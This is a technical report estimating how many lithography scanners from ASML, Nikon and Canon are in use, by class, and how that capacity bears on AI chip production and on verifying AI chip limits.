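# How many lithography scanners the world has, where they are, and how much AI chip output they support

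## What lithography scanners do and how the classes differ

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers by projecting light through a mask. Factories need scanners to make advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models. No public register lists the scanners in use, so estimates of their number, locations and potential AI chip output have to rely on sales records, chipmakers' statements and factory output. These estimates have to treat each class of scanner separately, because the oldest type still on sale prints features more than twenty times larger than the newest.

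### How a chip gets its layers

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's scanners, lists up to seven steps for each layer in its *Strategic report* for 2025. The factory deposits a film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. It coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and sends the wafer to the scanner, which prints the pattern into the resist. Baking and developing the resist fixes the pattern, leaving some parts of the film covered and others bare. Reactive gases remove the bare parts. The factory may then bombard the semiconductor with ions to adjust its electrical properties, and it strips off the remaining resist before depositing the next film. A finished wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

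Inside the scanner, light passes through the mask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the first, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. ASML lists the size of one print, or field, as 26 by 33 mm for the TWINSCAN NXT:2050i, a typical modern machine that shrinks the pattern fourfold. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 such fields. The machine finishes 295 wafers an hour, or one every twelve seconds, which leaves roughly 0.15 seconds per field. It is this fast partly because it has two wafer stages and measures the next wafer while it exposes the current one. An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner to print one pattern, so a wafer whose design has 50 patterns needs at least 50 passes.

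Two kinds of machine do this job, steppers and scanners. A stepper exposes each field all at once. A scanner sweeps a narrow slit of light across the mask while the wafer moves in sync beneath the lens, so the optics have to be near-perfect only over the slit, and the machine can correct focus and alignment as it goes. Slides by ASML (2023) date the move from steppers ("step & repeat") to scanners ("step & scan") to the 1990s. Manufacturers still use steppers for coarse layers and chip packaging, and counts of lithography scanners normally include them.

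### What sets the resolution

The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, which in a dense row of lines is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. λ is the wavelength of the light. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes NA, the numerical aperture, as a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. It equals the sine of half the angle of the light cone, times the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. NA cannot reach 1 in air but can in water, which is why immersion lithography puts water in that gap. k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the shape of the illumination, the resist and the corrections drawn into the mask. ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* puts the physical limit of k1 at 0.25.

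For immersion ArF, a k1 of 0.30 gives a resolution of 0.30 × 193 / 1.35 = 43 nm. The results of the same calculation for every class are below, next to the resolution ASML states for a real machine.

| Class | λ (nm) | NA | CD at k1 = 0.30 (nm) | CD at the limit, k1 = 0.25 (nm) | ASML's stated resolution (nm) | k1 that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 | 0.65 | 168 | 140 | 220 | 0.39 |
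| KrF | 248 | 0.80 | 93 | 78 | 110 | 0.35 |
| Dry ArF | 193 | 0.93 | 62 | 52 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Immersion ArF | 193 | 1.35 | 43 | 36 | 38 | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 8 | 0.33 |

The apertures and resolutions are ASML's figures for the TWINSCAN XT:400L (i-line, with its high-resolution option), XT:860N (KrF) and NXT:2050i (immersion), and for the two EUV platforms in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. The dry ArF row uses the aperture of the TWINSCAN NXT:1470 and the stated resolution of its sister model, the XT:1460K.

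Immersion ArF already resolves 38 nm at a k1 of 0.27, so refining the process further could improve resolution by only about 2 nm. EUV resolves finer features because its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than makes up for its much smaller aperture. Process names such as "3 nm" label generations of manufacturing technology, and no scanner in the table prints a 3 nm feature.

### Printing one layer in several exposures

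A chipmaker without a fine enough machine can still print a fine pattern by splitting it up, a technique called multi-patterning. Suppose a layer needs parallel lines 50 nm apart from centre to centre, a critical dimension of 25 nm. An immersion scanner can't print them all in one exposure, but it can easily print every second line, since those are 100 nm apart, a critical dimension of 50 nm. So the factory exposes the odd-numbered lines and etches them into a hard film under the resist. It then coats the wafer with resist again, and exposes and etches the even-numbered lines using a second mask. The layer needs two masks, two exposures and two rounds of etching. With an EUV machine, it would need one of each.

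The second exposure also has to land in the right place. If it falls 5 nm to one side, the gaps between the lines alternate between 20 and 30 nm instead of all being 25 nm. Chipmakers therefore pay for overlay, the accuracy with which one pattern lands on another. Herman Boom, who runs ASML's DUV business (all its machines other than EUV), gave overlay figures in his investor-day slides, Boom (2024), *DUV 產品和商業機會* ("DUV products and business opportunity"). Patterns printed by two of the newest immersion machines align to within 1.0 nm. For KrF machines, which print coarser layers, 6 to 7.5 nm is good enough.

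One variant replaces the second pass through the scanner with extra deposition and etching. The factory prints lines 100 nm apart, grows a thin film on both sides of each one and then removes the original lines, which leaves two lines for every one printed. It usually still needs further exposures to trim the line ends. The load on the scanners therefore depends on the chipmaker's recipe as well as on the machine.

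At the 7 nm generation, DUV multi-patterning takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. EUV users are now starting to need multi-patterning too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms that design them, plans to multi-pattern with 0.33-aperture EUV on its coming A16 and A14 processes, without using High-NA. For his forecasts in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (2024), Amit Harchandani, ASML's head of corporate marketing, counted one High-NA exposure as two ordinary EUV exposures.

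### The classes and their speeds

The models below are those in ASML's catalogue in November 2026, with rated wafers per hour in brackets where ASML or Tom's Hardware gives a figure.

| Class | Wavelength | Typical uses | Current ASML models (wafers per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | Finest layers of logic below 2 nm and of leading memory; volume production expected from 2027 | EXE:5200B (175), EXE:5000 (110) |
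| EUV | 13.5 nm | Most intricate layers of logic at 7 nm and below, and of leading memory | NXE:3800E (220), NXE:3600D (160), NXE:3400C |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm, through water | Critical and mid-critical layers; multi-patterning | NXT:2150i (310), NXT:2100i (295), NXT:2050i (295), NXT:2000i, NXT:1980Fi (330) |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | Layers down to about 65 nm | NXT:1470 (over 300), XT:1460K |
| KrF | 248 nm | Metal, via and implant layers | NXT:870B (400), NXT:870 (330), XT:860N (260), XT:860M, XT:1060K (205) |
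| i-line | 365 nm | Coarse layers, the "staircases" of 3D flash memory, packaging | XT:400M, XT:260 (270) |

(A via is a vertical connection between two layers of wiring. An implant layer marks where the ions go.)

These ratings are maximums, and they aren't all based on the same conditions. Throughput depends on the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of resist must receive. ASML rates the TWINSCAN NXE:3800E at 30 millijoules per square centimetre but the TWINSCAN EXE:5200B at 50, so the table makes the High-NA machine look slower by comparison than it is. A process that needs more than the rated dose will run below the rated throughput. High-NA optics also expose only half the usual field, so a large chip needs two exposures stitched together. Tom's Hardware lists the EXE:5200B at 135 wafers an hour in that mode. Figures vary even for a single model. ASML specifies 220 wafers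 an hour for the NXE:3800E, its chief executive has said 230, and the first ones ran at 195 before upgrades.

Daily output is a better check. ASML reports in *DUV lithography systems* that its latest immersion machines can exceed 6,000 wafers a day. A machine rated at 295 wafers an hour would process 7,080 a day if it never paused, so 6,000 is about 85% of the rating. Boom showed new high-end immersion machines settling at 5,000 a day within two to three weeks of installation, which is closer to 70%. The fleet as a whole is also slower than the latest models. ASML shipped its first NXT:2150i and TWINSCAN NXT:870B machines only in 2024 (*Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024*, 2025), and older immersion models still in factories started out at around 190 wafers an hour.

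### One chip, several machines

Factories use the classes in the table together rather than replacing each class with the one above it. EUV machines print an advanced chip's finest patterns, immersion machines print the next finest, and KrF machines print the implant layers and wider wiring, for which ASML recommends the TWINSCAN XT:1060K. Using a finer machine than a layer needs wastes expensive capacity. DUV machines still print most layers, even on the newest chips.

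ASML has given conflicting figures for how many layers of a chip need EUV. On its DUV web page, the company writes of "one or two", and Tom's Hardware reports "a handful" for TSMC's 3 nm process. Harchandani gave 2025 averages of 19 to 21 EUV exposures for logic at 7 nm and below, and 5 for DRAM, the main type of working memory. His figures deserve more trust because ASML built its revenue forecast on them, while the web page is a general explainer.

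An AI accelerator, the type of processor used in AI data centres, requires more of these machines than a single chip does. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, made of DRAM chips from a different factory with its own EUV, immersion and dry scanners. The processor and the memory then sit together on an interposer, a slab of fine wiring, and ASML now sells an i-line scanner for that work, the TWINSCAN XT:260. Substitution between classes works well in only one direction. An immersion scanner can print a KrF layer, but a KrF scanner cannot print an immersion layer without multi-patterning, and often not even then. A shortage in any one class can hold up the finished product, so the total number of scanners is a poor guide to AI chip output.

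Only ASML makes EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware puts its share of the whole lithography market at about 83%. Its two established rivals, Nikon and Canon, are both Japanese. Nikon sells ArF, KrF and i-line machines. Canon sells KrF and i-line machines and has long done good business in packaging, as Bits&Chips noted in *ASML's XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*. In *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (2024), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, assumed that ASML would have 90% of the immersion market and 65% of the dry market in 2030.

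### Why anyone wants a count

Most proposals for verifiable limits on AI start with the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes how inspectors could check compliance with rules on large training runs, partly by monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can amass a large untracked stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that caps the scale of training and relies on tracking AI chips. Under either scheme, inspectors can count the chips that owners declare, but they need an independent way to estimate how many undeclared ones might exist. Scanner data can provide one, because the number of machines, their speed and the number of passes each wafer needs limit how many chips factories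 could have made. Scanners are also far harder to hide than chips. Intel says a High-NA machine weighs 150,000 kg, travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Tom's Hardware. The limit is tightest for EUV, which has one supplier and few buyers. It is loose for DUV because thousands of those machines also make chips for cars, phones and factory equipment, so an inspector would have to know what each plant was printing as well as which machines it owned.

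## Counting ASML's DUV machines from sales and survival

ASML publishes how many machines it sells each year, but no list of the ones still running. An estimate of the installed base (the machines standing at customers' sites and still in use) therefore has to combine sales with a survival rate, the share of machines ever sold that are still in use:

I(T) = Σ N(y) × S(T − y)

I(T) is the installed base at the end of year T, N(y) is the number of new machines sold in year y, and S(T − y) is the share of machines of that age still in use. The sum runs over every year of sales. If a company sells 100 machines a year for ten years and 1% of those in use go out of use each year, 956 of the 1,000 machines sold are still running at the end.

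The sum can also start from a known count at some earlier date, T₀:

I(T) = I(T₀) + new machines sold since T₀ − machines retired since T₀

This version works better for ASML because the company has given a total for the end of 2022. The calculation needs only sales and retirements after that date, not a guess about how each year's machines have aged since the early 1990s.

### Sales since 2023

ASML's annual reports break its sales down by class. The DUV classes add up to 374 machines for 2024 and 279 for 2025, which match the DUV totals in the *Financial performance* section of the 2025 report.

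| Class | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion ArF | 125 | 129 | 131 | 385 |
| Dry ArF | 32 | 28 | 16 | 76 |
| KrF | 184 | 152 | 78 | 414 |
| i-line | 55 | 65 | 54 | 174 |
| All DUV | 396 | 374 | 279 | 1,049 |

ASML alone sold 1,049 DUV machines in three years. A world total near 1,000 cannot be right, because it would exclude machines sold before 2023 and those made by Nikon and Canon.

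Immersion sales barely changed over the period, while KrF sales fell by more than half and dry ArF sales by exactly half. ASML's revenue from systems rose 12.4% in 2025, to €24.5 billion, even though it sold 91 fewer lithography machines than the year before, because it sold more of the expensive EUV and immersion machines and fewer of the cheaper ones. An estimate of machine sales based on revenue would therefore show a rise instead of a fall.

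ASML (2026) reports sales of 67 new and 12 used lithography machines in the first quarter of 2026, and 86 new and 5 used in the second. These figures include EUV and don't separate the classes, but ASML's production capacity allows a rough split. ASML put its 2026 capacity at around 65 EUV machines, excluding High-NA, and around 130 immersion machines, so half a year's output would be about 32 EUV and 65 immersion machines. The actual first-half numbers are probably a little lower, because ASML expected much higher revenue in the third quarter (€11 billion to €12 billion) than in the second (€9.3 billion). If ASML sold 30 EUV and 60 immersion machines, the other 63 of the 153 new machines were in the remaining classes. In the same proportions as 2025 sales, those would be about 33 KrF, 23 i-line and 7 dry ArF machines. ASML would then have added around 123 new DUV machines in the half-year,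 including immersion.

### Which sales to leave out

Some of the machines in the table do not add to the world's stock, because ASML buys back machines that its customers no longer need, refurbishes them and sells them again. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, the company has done this since 1997 with the PAS 5500, a machine family it launched in 1991. A single PAS 5500 that ASML first sold in 1998 and resold in 2024 appears twice in its sales.

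Used machines made up 38 of the 418 lithography sales in 2024 and 27 of the 327 in 2025, or 8% to 9%. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article for ASML's website, reported that ASML refurbishes around 30 machines in a typical year. All the machines it had refurbished by then were DUV. Assuming 30 used machines were sold in 2023, subtracting the three-year total of 95 leaves about 955 new ones.

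The error grows with the number of years summed. ASML had refurbished and resold more than 600 machines by the end of 2025, so a total of every sale it ever reported would be about 10% too high from this cause alone. Immersion sales need little correction and the i-line and KrF figures need more, because 20 to 25 of the roughly 30 machines in Powers's typical year are PAS 5500s, a family ASML never made in an immersion version.

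Machines resold without ASML's involvement are not counted twice, because those sales never enter ASML's accounts. The American memory maker Micron, for example, sold off its 200 mm equipment in the few years after chipmakers began moving to 300 mm wafers in 2000, according to ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500*. Such sales do make it harder to tell which country or company has a machine now, and ASML can lose track of a machine once the new owner has someone else maintain it.

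ASML can also retire the machines it buys back. Powers describes the company buying outdated models to upgrade their modules and reuse the upgraded modules in newer machines. ASML also takes spare parts from machines that its customers have decommissioned. In both cases, the old machine permanently leaves the stock.

ASML's headline figure for 2025 is 535 "system sales in units", but only 327 of those are lithography machines. The other 208 are metrology and inspection tools, which measure wafers or look for defects. Counting all 535 as scanners would overstate the year's sales by 64%. Excluding EUV machines from the 327 leaves 279 DUV machines.

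Timing causes a smaller error. ASML can recognise a sale, meaning count it in its accounts for a period, months after the machine has left the factory. If it recognised every DUV machine three months after shipping, its 2025 sales would omit about 70 machines that had already reached customers, judging by that year's pace. Its 2023 sales would include about 100 machines that customers had received in late 2022, and a count for the end of 2022 would probably have included those already. The two errors mostly cancel, leaving the three-year total about 30 machines too high. The distortion can be proportionally much larger in a single quarter, so the split for early 2026 above is less reliable than the annual figures.

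### What "95% still in use" means

ASML reported that 95% of the systems it had sold in the past 30 years were still active at the end of 2025. That share is unusually high for industrial equipment, and it is based partly on records and partly on assumption.

ASML keeps track of the active machines in its installed base. Some machines, though, no longer get service from ASML, and the company cannot be sure which of those still run. For this group it assumes, from past experience, that 33% are still active. The size of the group follows from the 95%. If u is the share of all machines sold that ASML no longer services, and every machine that it does service is active, then

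0.95 = (1 − u) + 0.33u

u = 0.05 / 0.67 = 0.075

Out of every 1,000 machines sold, ASML services 925, so about 7.5% are unserviced. ASML assumes that 25 of the other 75 are running, which leaves 50 that are gone.

The table below shows how the survival rate changes when the 33% figure varies and u stays at 7.5%. The last column applies each rate to a fleet of 5,900 DUV machines, the central estimate derived later.

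| Share of unserviced machines still running | Survival rate | DUV machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.5% | 5,750 |
| 10% | 93.3% | 5,790 |
| 33% (ASML's assumption) | 95.0% | 5,900 |
| 50% | 96.3% | 5,980 |
| 100% | 100% | 6,210 |

The assumption is weak, but it covers so few machines that even the extreme cases would lower the total by only 3% or raise it by 5%. It seems more likely to make the total too low than too high, since a chipmaker that has lost ASML's support may have every reason to keep its machine running. ASML notes that export controls limit the service it can guarantee. A machine cut off for that reason could well be in better condition than one whose owner stopped paying for maintenance because it was worn out, so past experience with worn-out machines is a poor guide to those cut off by export controls.

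The 7.5% is an upper estimate because the calculation counts every scrapped machine as part of the unserviced group. If ASML instead removes the machines it knows were scrapped before applying the 33%, the uncertain group is smaller, and so is the possible error. For example, if ASML knew that 3% of all machines sold had been scrapped, only the other two percentage points of loss would come from the assumption, and the uncertain group would be 0.02 / 0.67, or 3% of sales.

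Rounding matters about as much. A survival rate rounded to 95% could be anything from 94.5% to 95.5%, a difference of about 60 machines in a fleet this size.

ASML also describes the denominator in two ways. It says the indicator covers systems sold in the past 30 years, but its explanation of the method refers to all the EUV, DUV and PAS 5500 systems it has ever sold. A strict 30-year window at the end of 2025 would leave out PAS 5500s sold in the first half of the 1990s. Both readings exclude the machines ASML sold between its founding in 1984 and the launch of the PAS 5500, though few of those are likely to matter now.

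The figure seems to include refurbished machines, so a machine sold twice could count twice. That would raise the reported survival rate, because ASML only resells machines that still work. If 600 resales were added to both the machines sold and the machines in use, a reported rate of 95% would correspond to a true rate of about 94.5%, a difference too small to change the estimate.

ASML's own climate accounting poses a more serious challenge, because it assumes that each machine lasts 20 years when estimating lifetime emissions. That figure is better read as an accounting convention than as the age at which machines stop running. If every machine did stop at 20, nearly all the PAS 5500s would be gone, and the DUV fleet would be closer to 4,100 than 5,900. But ASML says its lifetime estimate is uncertain, and elsewhere it reports lifetimes of more than 20 years. It has also told PAS 5500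 owners that it will service those machines until at least 2035, when the oldest will be over 40. It would hardly promise that if most of them were already gone.

The 95% figure implies a very low rate of loss. If ASML had sold the same number of machines every year for 30 years, an annual loss of about a third of one percent would leave 95% in use. For a fleet of 5,900, that is about 20 machines a year. ASML's sales have grown, so the average machine is younger than in this example and the true rate must be somewhat higher.

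### The total at the end of 2025

The count starts with Powers, who wrote that more than 5,000 ASML machines were at work in chip factories at the end of 2022. Perhaps 200 of these were EUV machines. "More than 5,000" presumably means fewer than 5,500, since a company describing its success would otherwise have chosen a larger round number. Subtracting the EUV machines leaves between 4,800 and 5,300 DUV machines, with a midpoint of 5,050.

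Sales of new machines from 2023 to 2025 add about 955. Retirements can be estimated from the survival rate, which Powers gave as approximately 95% in November 2023, the same as ASML's figure for the end of 2025. If 5% of the machines ever sold were gone at both dates, the number gone grew by 5% of 955, or about 48. Because ASML rounds the rate, the number of retirements could be from zero to about 105.

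The central estimate is therefore 5,050 + 955 − 48 = 5,957. Subtracting 30 for the late recognition of sales leaves 5,927, or about 5,900. The starting count contributes most of the uncertainty. The result ranges from about 5,600, with the lowest starting count and the most retirements, to about 6,250, with the highest starting count and no retirements. Allowing for an error in the 33% as well widens the range to roughly 5,500 to 6,500.

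ASML's plans for refurbishment offer a separate check. They give approximate numbers for each older family:

- PAS 5500: 1,800
- TWINSCAN AT: 200
- TWINSCAN XT: 2,000
- TWINSCAN NXT:1950, NXT:1960, NXT:1970 and NXT:1980: 1,000

These add up to 5,000, excluding EUV machines and newer NXT models such as the NXT:2000i and its successors (immersion), the NXT:1470 (dry ArF) and the NXT:870 (KrF). There are at least several hundred of the newer models, so this method gives roughly 5,400 to 5,700 DUV machines.

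That is below the central estimate, though mostly inside the range. Part of the gap may come from outdated ASML figures. Powers had already given a count of 1,800 PAS 5500s in 2023, so ASML does not seem to revise these figures every year. If its figure for the XT family is also a few years old, it would miss many recent machines, because ASML sold 664 dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines from 2023 to 2025 and still makes XT models in all three classes. Correcting for that could close most of the gap. Still, the check suggests that 6,500 is less likely than 5,500.

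It also settles whether Powers's starting count of 5,000 "machines" included metrology tools, which would have made the number of scanners much lower. The families in the refurbishment plans are all lithography machines, and they reach 5,000 by themselves.

On these figures, the PAS 5500 generation makes up nearly a third of the fleet. These machines are the main reason estimates of the DUV fleet can differ so much, since a count that starts in 2005 or assumes a 20-year life will miss almost all of them. Powers put their survival rate at about 95%, which implies that ASML sold around 1,900. It is odd that the oldest family has the same survival rate as the whole fleet, which includes machines only a few months old. Losses may have been heavier in the generation that followed. ASML is preparing owners of the remaining 200 AT machines for the end of support, and it has no refurbishment programme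 for them like the one for the PAS 5500. Alternatively, both figures may be rough, and the true rate for the PAS 5500 may be a few points lower. If it were 90%, about 1,700 would remain instead of 1,800.

### Splitting the total by class

The total is easier to estimate than the number in each class, because ASML does not report how many machines of each class are in use. The available evidence differs by class.

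**Immersion ArF.** About 1,000 of ASML's NXT:1950, NXT:1960, NXT:1970 and NXT:1980 immersion machines are in use. ASML sold 385 immersion machines from 2023 to 2025. Some of those were NXT:1980s, which it still offers, but it had also sold newer models before 2023, so a reasonable range for the newer models is 250 to 500. Perhaps 100 to 250 of the first immersion machines, which belonged to the XT family, also survive. The total is 1,350 to 1,750 machines, with a midpoint of 1,550, or about 12 years of sales at the 2025 rate.

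Immersion machines are the most important DUV class for advanced chips and the fastest growing. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 170 machines, and is looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 220. If customers bought all of them, along with the 130 planned for 2026, the immersion fleet would grow by a third in three years.

**KrF.** ASML (2008) announced in April 2008 that it had shipped its 1,000th KrF machine. That was 17 years after it launched the PAS 5500, so it averaged about 59 a year if most of the shipments came after the launch. If new sales continued at that pace through 2022, ASML sold about 870 more. The 414 sales from 2023 to 2025 include used machines, so about 370 were new. The total is 2,240 machines sold, of which 95%, or about 2,100, would still be in use.

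The estimate's weakest input is the number of new machines sold per year between 2008 and 2022. The estimate drops to about 1,900 with 45 machines a year instead of 59 and a survival rate of 92.5%, and rises to about 2,450 with 80 a year and a rate of 96%. Recent sales lend some support to the middle of that range, because KrF machines have had both very strong years and ordinary ones. ASML sold 184 in 2023, 152 in 2024 and 78 in 2025.

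A KrF machine from that first thousand prints far fewer wafers an hour than a new one. ASML rated its KrF machines at 150 wafers an hour in 2008, and it rates the NXT:870B at 400. At those ratings, 1,000 of the old machines could do the work of 375 new ones. This overstates the gap somewhat, because ASML also sells upgrades that make older machines faster. But a count of machines alone still overstates older machines' share of the world's printing capacity.

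**Dry ArF and i-line.** Subtracting the central estimates for immersion and KrF from the total of 5,900 leaves 2,250 dry ArF and i-line machines. From 2023 to 2025, ASML sold 76 dry ArF machines and 174 i-line machines, a ratio of 30 to 70. If the 2,250 machines split in the same ratio, about 680 would be dry ArF and 1,570 would be i-line.

The older part of the fleet probably has a higher share of i-line machines. ASML's most successful model up to 2004 was an i-line stepper, the PAS 5500/100, and dry ArF came into use later than i-line. Adjusting the split slightly for this gives about 600 dry ArF machines and 1,650 i-line machines. These two estimates are the least certain, because any error in the total or in the other two classes carries over to them. If the KrF estimate is 300 too high, for example, their combined estimate is 300 too low.

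The table shows the results. The mid-2026 figures include estimated sales for the first half of the year and are rounded to the nearest 50.

| Class | New and used sales, 2023–2025 | In use, end of 2025 | Range | In use, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion ArF | 385 | 1,550 | 1,350–1,750 | 1,600 |
| Dry ArF | 76 | 600 | 400–800 | 600 |
| KrF | 414 | 2,100 | 1,850–2,450 | 2,150 |
| i-line | 174 | 1,650 | 1,250–2,100 | 1,650 |
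| All ASML DUV | 1,049 | 5,900 | 5,500–6,500 | 6,000 |

The range for the total is narrower than the sum of the class ranges, because a machine placed in the wrong class still counts towards the total.

Factories make AI chips on 300 mm wafers, which the PAS 5500 cannot handle. Refurbished PAS 5500s go to makers of sensors, tiny mechanical devices and optical chips, among others. Excluding the 1,800 PAS 5500s leaves about 4,100 ASML DUV machines relevant to AI chips, including all of the immersion machines. The i-line count shrinks the most. If 1,100 of the PAS 5500s are i-line machines, only about 550 of ASML's i-line machines can take a 300 mm wafer.

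## Machines from Nikon, Canon and Chinese makers

Nikon and Canon probably built nearly half of the DUV machines now in use, but only about a tenth of the immersion machines. Chinese makers have delivered several hundred steppers for coarse work and a few scanners for testing. All these estimates are rougher than the one for ASML. Neither Japanese company publishes a survival rate for its chipmaking machines, and many of Nikon's date from the 1990s or earlier. The companies' annual figures also cover different periods, because Nikon's financial year ends in March and Canon's and ASML's end in December.

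### Nikon's sales

The first two rows below come from Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Year ended March 31, 2015*, and the rest from Nikon's *Reference Data*, published in May 2026. The class columns include refurbished machines.

| Year to March | Immersion ArF | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line and similar | Total | Of which refurbished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
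| 2015 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 13 |
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 45 | 18 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 | 46 | 15 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 27 | 5 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 29 | 6 |

Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data* (2017) lists 6 immersion and 5 dry ArF machines for the year to March 2016, and 9 immersion and 8 dry machines for the year to March 2017.

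A third of the machines Nikon sold in the four years to March 2026 were refurbished (48 of 146), compared with 8% to 9% of ASML's recent sales. Only the other 98 added to the world's stock. The i-line column includes a small exposure system that Nikon calls a "Mini Step & Repeat", so not all of those machines are full-size steppers.

Nikon's sales were once far higher. *Stepper production stepping up at Nikon* (2002), an archived item on the news site optics.org, put the company's expected shipments for its 1995 financial year at around 600 steppers for chipmaking. That is four times as many as it sold in the four years to March 2026 combined.

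Press accounts of the more recent decline contain two errors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*, Nikon shipped 11 ArF machines in the year to March 2024 and none in the next three quarters. The 11 were all immersion machines, and Nikon also sold 8 dry ArF machines that year, for a total of 19. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*, also reports no sales in those three quarters, but only for immersion machines. Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026) shows one immersion sale between April and September 2024, though the claim could still be true of new machines if that one was refurbished. Nikon sold two more immersion machines in the first three months of 2025, then none from April 2025 to March 2026.

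The main cause was Nikon's dependence on one customer. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel once placed 80% of Nikon's ArF orders and then cut its spending. In the year to March 2023, Nikon told investors that it planned to more than double unit sales of ArF machines by the year to March 2026, with at least half going to other customers (Hamatani, *Precision Equipment Business*). It sold three ArF machines that year, all of them dry. Nikon's chief executive, Ohmura (2026), conceded that other business had not made up for the fall in orders from the "core customer".

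Other chipmakers have been hard to win because most of them already own ASML machines. A new scanner has to line up its patterns with layers that an ASML machine has already printed, which is difficult, according to van Gerven (2026) in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*. Nikon is developing an immersion platform with a new lens and wafer stage that it says will be compatible with ASML's machines. It plans to give a large chipmaker a prototype by 2027 and to launch the platform between April 2028 and March 2029, according to Chiang in *Nikon aims to reclaim market share with ASML-compatible ArF immersion lithography system*.

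Meanwhile, Nikon is trying to sell its existing models for less than ASML charges. Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) describes increasingly specific requests from several large chipmakers for its newest immersion and dry ArF scanners. But Nikon forecasts selling only three immersion machines in the year to March 2027, about as many as ASML sells in eight days. Given how far Nikon missed its last plan, it will probably add almost nothing to the world's immersion capacity before 2028.

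### How many Nikon machines are still in use

Nikon's yearly sales figures have too many gaps to add up, so the best starting point is a known total. Hamatani said that Nikon had shipped more than 9,000 lithography machines and that more than 4,000 were in service at customers' plants. These figures imply that about 44% of the machines were still in service, compared with 95% for ASML.

The total also includes machines that make flat-panel displays. In its press releases, Nikon claims more than 8,000 semiconductor lithography systems "installed worldwide". That is twice the number of machines in service, so it must include every semiconductor system Nikon ever delivered. This leaves about 1,000 display machines delivered. If between half and all of those still run, 3,000 to 3,500 of the 4,000 machines in service make chips, with a midpoint of about 3,250.

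If Nikon's machines are 27 years old on average, counting those already scrapped, a loss of 3% a year would leave 44% of them in use. At that rate, about 280 of the 3,250 would have gone out of use in the three years to the end of 2025, while Nikon sold about 75 new ones. The fleet would therefore have shrunk to roughly 3,000 machines.

Nikon may have counted only the machines it still services. ASML assumes that a third of its own unserviced machines are running. If the same is true of the 5,000 machines missing from Nikon's count, they would add more than 1,600 to the total. That seems high for machines this old, but it is possible enough that the top of the range should be well above the central estimate. A reasonable range is 2,300 to 4,500.

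Hamatani's total does not separate immersion machines, so this estimate uses Nikon's sales. Nikon launched its first immersion scanner in 2006. It sold 51 in the eight years with figures above, or about 6 a year. At that pace, it would have sold another 32 from April 2017 to March 2022. Sales before April 2013 are harder to judge. Nikon was a stronger competitor then, and sales of 10 to 25 machines a year would add 70 to 175, for a total of 153 to 258. If 85% of them are distinct machines still in use, Nikon has about 175 immersion machines in factories, with a range of 120 to 250.

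Nikon sold 54 dry ArF machines in the same eight years, slightly more than its immersion machines, and it had been selling them for longer, so 250 is a fair guess for that class. The other 2,575 machines would be KrF and i-line. In the six years when the table lists both classes, Nikon sold 29 KrF and 112 i-line machines. The same ratio gives about 525 KrF and 2,050 i-line machines. The true share of KrF could easily be half or double that, because recent sales are weak evidence of what Nikon sold in the 1990s.

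Few if any of the 600 steppers from 1995 could handle the 300 mm wafers that AI chips need. Perhaps only a few hundred of Nikon's 3,000 machines are relevant to AI chip production.

### Canon

Canon sells only KrF and i-line machines, but it sells many more of them than Nikon does. *Japan's Canon says interest in new chipmaking tools exceed expectations* (Nussey and Uranaka, 2024) reports that Canon sold 187 machines in 2023 and expected to sell 247 in 2024. The article attributes the expected rise to demand for power chips and for the graphics processors used in AI. These figures exclude Canon's nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it.

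In October 2025, Canon projected sales of 241 machines for that year, 50 KrF and 191 i-line. Its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) projects 238 for 2026, 69 KrF and 169 i-line. The shift towards KrF fits the "sharp rise" in memory makers' willingness to invest that Canon reported there. The 2026 total may be optimistic, because Canon sold 44 machines in the first quarter and would have to average about 65 in each of the other three, compared with 54 in the third quarter of 2025.

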